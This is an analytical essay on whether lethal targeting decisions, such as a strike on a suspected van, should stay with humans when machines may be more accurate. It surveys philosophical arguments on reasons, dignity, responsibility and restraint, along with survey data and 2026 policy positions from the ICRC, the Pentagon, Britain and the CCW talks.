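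Software can also give people reasons to doubt a target. Besides showing the assumptions behind its estimate, it could list what nobody has checked, such as the van's earlier journeys, and let the commander open those records with one click. That would partly answer Davidovic's objection, because the commander could look for evidence the agent had left out, but it wouldn't help with records the agent had never found.

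The alerts about old intelligence at Minab apparently came from software of this kind, and people ignored them. Designers could make alerts harder to ignore by blocking a target until a named officer records a new check. But too many warnings make each one less useful. If 600 of 1,000 targets carried an alert and five of those were really schools or clinics, 119 of every 120 alerts would be false alarms. Software could shorten the list by comparing old and new satellite photographs and flagging only the sites that had changed. Central Command has since expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), though this could bring back the same bias if officers trust the verification too readily.

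Armed forces could test whether their officers' approvals are judgements by including deliberately wrong recommendations in realistic exercises. Some should contain a visible error, such as a child in the video. Others should leave out an important fact that an officer could find by asking. If officers approve nearly all of these recommendations, they need more time, better access to the evidence or fewer targets before the force relies on their approval in a real strike.

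## Whether a human should decide even if a machine is more accurate

Suppose an army runs such exercises and finds that, in cases like the van, a machine hits fewer families than its crews do and lets no more attackers through. Nobody has shown that such a machine exists, but imagining one helps us separate the objections that better engineering could remove from those that would remain.

Philosophers and lawyers have given four main reasons to leave the decision to a person even if a machine is more accurate. They say that a machine can't kill for the right reasons, that being killed by one violates a person's dignity, that nobody can be held responsible for its mistakes, and that it would show no restraint beyond what the law requires.

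### Acting for the right reasons

Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015), in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*, defend an argument that runs roughly as follows:

1. Whoever chooses to kill someone in war should do it for the right reasons, such as that the person is a threat.
2. Acting for a reason takes mental states such as beliefs and desires, which AI systems lack.
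3. An autonomous weapon chooses whom to kill.
4. There is therefore a moral objection to using one, even if it picks exactly the targets that a good soldier would.

One example offered in support of the first premise is a racist soldier who wants to kill members of an ethnic group but only ever kills lawful targets. Most people would object to sending him to fight, even if the results were the same as with another soldier. They would also object to an army of sociopaths who follow the rules without caring about anyone's life.

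A missile doesn't act for reasons either, but it doesn't select its targets. Purves and his co-authors accept that a landmine able to tell soldiers from civilians would face an objection that an ordinary mine does not, because only the discriminating mine selects its victims. They add that it would still be better in one respect, because it would spare civilians.

The main objection is that soldiers often have bad reasons. *Should autonomous weapons need a reason to kill* (2022) argues that a weapon incapable of acting for the wrong reason is preferable to soldiers who are likely, but not certain, to act for the right one. Purves and Jenkins conceded in a later paper with Skerker, *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, that the argument "cuts both ways". If most soldiers kill from evil motives, a concern about motives is a reason to replace them. A defender can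 reply that a sociopath, like a machine, has no hatred, and we still don't want him to decide who dies.

That reply shows that the lack of good reasons matters, but not how much. Purves and his co-authors treat it as a strong consideration that others can outweigh, for example if machines made significantly fewer mistakes. Their argument is most useful against a machine that is only as accurate as human crews. *Autonomous weapon systems and acting for the right reasons* (Simpson, 2024) rejects the argument even in that case. Whether the missile comes probably matters much more to a family in the van than whether whoever launched it had the right motives.

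### The dignity of the person killed

In 2013 Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, asked whether it might be inherently wrong to let machines decide whom to kill, even if they saved lives overall. The philosopher Peter Asaro had argued a year earlier that a decision to kill requires a human being to consider whether the killing is justified, much as a fair trial requires a human being to consider the case. Their reasoning can be set out like this:

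1. Everyone, including an enemy fighter, is entitled to have someone consider the value of their life before taking it.
2. Only a being that understands what a life is worth can do that.
3. A machine does not understand this. It compares sensor readings with a description of a target.
4. A machine that kills someone therefore wrongs them, even if they were a lawful target.

A Red Cross expert quoted in JURIST's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026) said that weapons aimed at people reduce human life to "data, algorithm, sensor and machine operations."

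However, much ordinary warfare fails the same test. An artillery crew firing at map coordinates doesn't consider the value of any particular person's life. The philosopher Leonard Kahn argues that opponents of autonomous weapons have not agreed on a feature that all such weapons have, that other weapons lack, and that always violates dignity. On his account, a weapon can respect dignity if it behaves as a responsible soldier would, which includes attacking only when necessary and minimising incidental harm to civilians. Heller points out that real soldiers often dehumanise the people they kill.

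Critics can reply that shelling strangers may also be undignified, but that a human commander can at least wonder who is in the van. Skerker and his co-authors offer a more precise answer based on what they call a martial contract, under which soldiers on each side give up their right not to be attacked, but only to opponents who can understand what a life is worth. A robot has no projects of its own and no sense of its own mortality, so it can't take over a soldier's permission to kill. This would explain why an artillery crew may kill an enemy soldier but a robot may not.

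The contract depends on the view that soldiers on both sides have an equal right to fight, which McMahan and others reject. It also doesn't benefit civilians. The family in the van never gave up any rights, so killing them wrongs them whether the killer is a person or a machine. If the machine would kill fewer families, following the contract would put civilians at greater risk so that fighters are killed by humans rather than machines. Skerker and colleagues don't say whether their objection outweighs this added risk.

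### Who answers for a mistake?

In a 2007 article called "Killer Robots", the philosopher Robert Sparrow argued that autonomous weapons would leave nobody to blame for the deaths they cause. Skerker and colleagues summarise the argument in premises, which in shortened form are:

1. A force may wage war only if we can fairly hold someone responsible for the deaths it causes.
2. We can't fairly blame the programmer or the commander for what an autonomous weapon chose to do.
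3. We can't fairly blame the weapon.
4. There is nobody else to blame.
5. A force therefore may not use autonomous weapons.

The second premise is doubtful. A commander who switches on a system knowing that it hits 7% of civilian vans has chosen to accept that risk. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), a position paper by the International Committee of the Red Cross, also maintains that a human always makes the decision to launch such a weapon and remains accountable for it.

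Sparrow could reply that the commander is responsible for running the risk but not for this particular death. If the risk was reasonable, the family has nobody to blame. But the same can happen when a person makes a reasonable mistake. The Pentagon punished nobody for the Kabul strike. Taken strictly, the first premise would rule out much human warfare.

If a person made the decision, investigators can at least question them, though a good log might be nearly as useful for finding out what went wrong. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* suggests building military robots that respond appropriately to blame. That might help correct a robot's behaviour, but no one would owe a victim's family an apology.

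A state can deal with much of this problem by naming, before it uses a machine, the officer who will answer for the machine's strikes and who will compensate the victims. If it refuses, Sparrow's argument is a good reason not to use the machine. The argument is a weaker reason to prefer a human crew that kills more people, since few families would accept a higher risk of death just to have someone to blame.

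### The girl with the goats

In *Army of None*, the former Army Ranger Paul Scharre describes hiding with his team on a ridge near Afghanistan's border with Pakistan in 2004. A girl of about five or six walked out of a village with two goats and made a slow loop around the soldiers. They later realised that she had been reporting their position by radio, and Taliban fighters soon arrived.

When the team afterwards discussed what they could have done differently, nobody suggested shooting her. Scharre thinks the law would have allowed it. A scout who reports a position for an attack is taking a direct part in hostilities, and the law sets no minimum age for that. He concludes that a robot programmed to follow the law perfectly would have killed her. His argument is that:

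1. The law permits some killings that would be seriously wrong.
2. Soldiers often recognise these cases and hold fire.
3. A machine built to apply the law would not.
4. Replacing soldiers with such machines would therefore lead to some terrible killings, all of them legal.

The story also raises a problem with the word "accurate". If testers score every decision by whether the target was lawful, they will count sparing the girl as an error. A machine could then score higher than human crews partly by shooting people whom the crews were right to spare.

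The obvious objection to the third premise is that developers could add a rule against shooting children and test machines on cases where the law permits an attack but a decent soldier would refuse. Scharre can reply that nobody will foresee every such case. For example, a commander might hold fire on a van full of fighters after seeing that they had forced a teenager to drive it, and a programmer might never have thought of that. A model with broad general knowledge could perhaps handle new cases, but a test of accuracy alone would not show that it can.

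Human discretion leads some soldiers to show more mercy than the law requires, but it also leads others to kill people whom the law protects. *In defense of virtuous autonomous systems* describes a 2006 US Army survey from Iraq and calls the number of war crimes that troops admitted or had seen "staggering". Ronald Arkin based much of his case for military robots on this survey. Whether human discretion protects people overall depends on how common each kind of behavior is. Scharre's story can't show that, but it does show that a fair comparison of humans and machines has to count both.

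### The duty to use the more accurate method

The case for handing over the decision is also a moral one:

1. Anyone planning an attack must take reasonable steps to avoid killing civilians.
2. The machine would kill fewer civilians than a crew, without exposing soldiers to more danger.
3. Using the machine is therefore a reasonable step, and anyone who refuses to take it is partly responsible for the extra deaths.

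Suppose that crews wrongly strike 10% of civilian vans and the machine strikes 7%. Over 1,000 civilian vans with three people in each, leaving the decision to crews would mean 30 more vans struck and 90 more people killed. *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Blog of the APA, 2022) makes the general point that objections to these weapons have to outweigh the strong moral reasons in their favour. The four arguments above have to meet that test, and an argument that would justify keeping human judgement if it led to no extra deaths may not justify it if it led to 90.

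One reply is that the machine would also kill some people whom the crew would have spared. If the crew would have avoided half of the machine's 70 mistakes, switching to the machine saves 65 civilian vans and destroys 35 others. This is not a strong objection if every family faces a lower risk than before. It is much stronger if the machine's mistakes fall mainly on one group, such as people from a district whose driving habits the developers never studied, because that group would be made less safe to make others safer.

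The second premise can also fail if the machine leads to more attacks, as Maven may have done in Somalia. If a force using the machine assesses 1,500 civilian vans instead of 1,000, it will hit 105 of them, more than the crew hit. The duty to spare civilians is then a reason both to choose the better judge and to limit how often the force attacks.

Finally, an army could require the crew and the machine to agree before a strike, rather than choose between them. The table is based on the assumption that each would correctly strike 90 out of 100 hostile vans.

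| Who has to favour a strike | Civilian vans hit, out of 1,000 | Hostile vans stopped, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Crew alone | 100 | 90 |
| Machine alone | 70 | 90 |
| Both, if half of the machine's mistakes also fool the crew | 35 | 85 |
| Both, if their mistakes are independent | 7 | 81 |

In the third row, keeping a human veto spares 35 more civilian vans than using the machine alone, but lets five more hostile ones through. Most people who care about civilian lives would accept that trade-off. So a machine that is more accurate than people can still be less accurate than the two together. The veto works only if the crew don't simply defer to the machine and if their second opinion arrives in time.

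The case for a human veto weakens as the machine improves. If the machine hit only one in 1,000 civilian vans and stopped 99 in 100 hostile vans, the crew could spare at most one more civilian van but would let about ten more hostile ones through. Anyone who still wanted a human to decide would have to rely on reasons, dignity, responsibility or restraint, and accept that soldiers would die as a result.

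### Deciding where and when a machine may act

A possible compromise is to let the machine pick individual targets, but only within narrow limits that people set in advance. The commander in the van case might assign a system to guard one kilometre of road for half an hour, and allow it to strike vehicles that ignore two warnings and that it classifies as carrying fighters.

This compromise would largely answer Sparrow's objection, because the commander could foresee roughly what the machine might do and take responsibility for it. It would partly answer Scharre's, since the commander could forbid strikes on vehicles with children in them. It would not satisfy those who object on grounds of dignity, because nobody would consider the lives of the people in this particular van. Purves and his co-authors would have a similar complaint. Supporters of the machine could accept the compromise, provided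 the limits didn't keep the machine out of places where it would save lives.

Lawyers disagree about whether a human decision made in advance is enough. The ICRC holds that people must judge whether an attack is lawful and can't delegate this to a machine. Before they switch on an autonomous weapon, they must therefore assess every strike it might make. That is realistic only if they tightly restrict what it can target, where it operates and how long it runs.

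Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, replies that the law requires verifying the particular object the weapon will hit. Nobody can finish doing this before a commander switches on a weapon that finds its own targets, because no particular target has been selected yet. Sari argues that if only people may make legal assessments, every autonomous weapon is illegal, a conclusion the ICRC itself doesn't accept.

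He divides verification into four tasks, which people and machines can share. One of his examples is the Harpy, an Israeli weapon that circles over an area and dives on enemy radars. The middle column below follows his analysis, and the right-hand column applies the same division to the van.

| Task | The Harpy | A machine guarding the road |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | It detects radar signals | It films the van, while people supply knowledge of the district |
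| Judging how reliable the information is | It compares each signal with a library of hostile radars | It estimates how much each cue is worth there and then |
| Deciding what kind of target is lawful | People decide beforehand that hostile radars are | People decide beforehand that vehicles carrying fighters are |
| Confirming that this target is one of them | The signal itself identifies the radar | It infers from the cues that this van is carrying fighters |

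The last task is easy for the Harpy because the feature it detects is the one that makes the radar a target. Sari contrasts it with the SPICE-250, a bomb that can recognise types of target from learned visual features, which are only proxies for what makes an object a lawful target. The van is harder still, because no visible feature distinguishes a van full of fighters from a van full of farm workers. People can decide the legal category in advance, but the machine would have to judge whether a particular van belongs to it, which is most of the difficulty.

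Sari concludes that a machine may lawfully perform all four tasks in some circumstances, if it can verify targets well enough and the military benefit outweighs the likely harm to civilians. If people can feasibly verify a target with more confidence than a machine, the duty to do "everything feasible" normally requires them to take part. By the same reasoning, an army with a more accurate machine would normally have to consult it, but would not necessarily have to let it decide alone.

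Sari's argument against the ICRC is logically valid but matters less for the van than it might seem. The ICRC could concede that a machine completes the verification of a radar and still hold that a van's purpose depends too much on context for a machine to verify. Sari also points out that the machine would need a way to handle proportionality. If it saw a child in the back of the van, it could ask the commander, weigh the child's life itself, or hold fire. Asking takes time, and he notes near-universal agreement that current systems can't do the weighing. Holding fire is the simplest option, but enemies who learned of it would have a reason to carry children.

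### What the public thinks

In late 2020, Ipsos surveyed people in 28 countries for the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which wants a ban on autonomous weapons. Of those surveyed, 62% opposed the use of these weapons and 21% supported it. About two-thirds of the opponents said that the weapons would cross a moral line because machines should not be allowed to kill. Ipsos didn't ask what people would think if the machines made fewer mistakes.

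In *Algorithmic Aversion?*, the political scientists Ondřej Rosendorf, Michal Smetana and Marek Vranka described an experiment with a large sample of Americans. Attitudes toward autonomous weapons depended significantly on whether people believed these weapons were more prone to error than weapons under human control. The researchers found only limited evidence that concern about dignity made people more likely to oppose them. Michael Horowitz found in 2016 that Americans also became more supportive when the weapons would protect American troops or when other countries were developing them.

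Much of the public opposition might therefore fade if people came to believe that the machine was more accurate. These studies are also several years old and predate the war with Iran. Opponents can still use surveys, because the Martens clause, a long-standing principle of the law of war, refers to the "dictates of public conscience". Sparrow has cited survey data to support his view that autonomous weapons are evil in themselves. Skerker and colleagues accept that such data are relevant but want them scrutinized before anyone treats them as decisive. A majority can be wrong about who should decide, and few of the people surveyed live where the strikes happen.

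### What institutions have decided

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants a treaty that would stop autonomous weapons from attacking targets like the van. Its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes banning autonomous weapons that target people and restricting the rest to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. A van becomes a military objective only through its use, so both rules would protect it. The paper gives the example of a bus that carries soldiers and then returns to purely civilian use before the weapon strikes.

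Some of the ICRC's reasons depend on how well machines perform. It finds it hard to imagine realistic fighting in which autonomous weapons could target people without a significant risk of illegal attacks. Other reasons would still apply if machines improved, including the danger that police forces or criminals would acquire such weapons. In August 2026 the ICRC's president and the UN secretary-general also called the autonomous targeting of humans a "moral red line", according to The Standard's *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons*. Their proposed rules cover only autonomous weapons, so an officer could still approve an attack on the van on a machine's recommendation.

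American policy does not require a person to choose each target. The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) calls for "appropriate" human judgement over the use of force, along with testing and a way for people to intervene if a weapon behaves unexpectedly. In June 2026 a presidential memorandum ordered the department to update the directive within 90 days. Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Hegseth that a rushed revision could endanger American troops and allies and asked how the department would protect commanders' ability to exercise judgement.

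The Pentagon had already begun to change its contracts. It issued three memoranda on AI on 9 January 2026, according to Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026). One ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into contracts for AI services (Defense One, 2026). Under such a clause, a supplier could not forbid a lawful use, even if it objected to machines that kill.

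Anthropic, whose model Claude was used in Maven, refused to accept this and in February 2026 insisted on excluding fully autonomous weapons and the mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic sued. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said current models were not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, but that such weapons might eventually prove critical to national defence. His objection was therefore mainly about accuracy, and a good enough machine could remove it. Under the June memorandum, as summarised by Small Wars Journal, officials are to write contracts that prevent suppliers from disabling critical systems without government approval.

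Britain's position is between those of the United States and the Red Cross. Its defence ministry said in 2022 that it had no intention of developing fully autonomous weapons, and that weapons must have "context-appropriate human involvement". The government's 2025 defence review included a plan for a "digital targeting web" linking sensors, commanders and weapons by 2027. A person could be involved in every strike from such a network and still have very little time for each one.

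States tried to settle the matter in Geneva in November 2026, at a review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. Campaigners counted 98 states that supported a binding agreement or were open to negotiating one, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). But all 128 parties have to agree. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing law was enough. Reuters' *States Agree to UN Talks Aiming to Regulate 'Killer Robots' by 2028* (2026) also lists Israel among the opponents. The conference gave a group of experts two more years to draft an agreement and left open whether it would be binding.

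The experts' June 2026 draft says that complying with the law requires human judgement and control, but not constant direct control. Sari finds two ways to read it. On the first reading, any division of work between people and machines is acceptable if it ensures that attacks are lawful, so a sufficiently accurate machine could decide whether to attack the van. On the second, people must always make some assessments themselves, however accurate the machine becomes.
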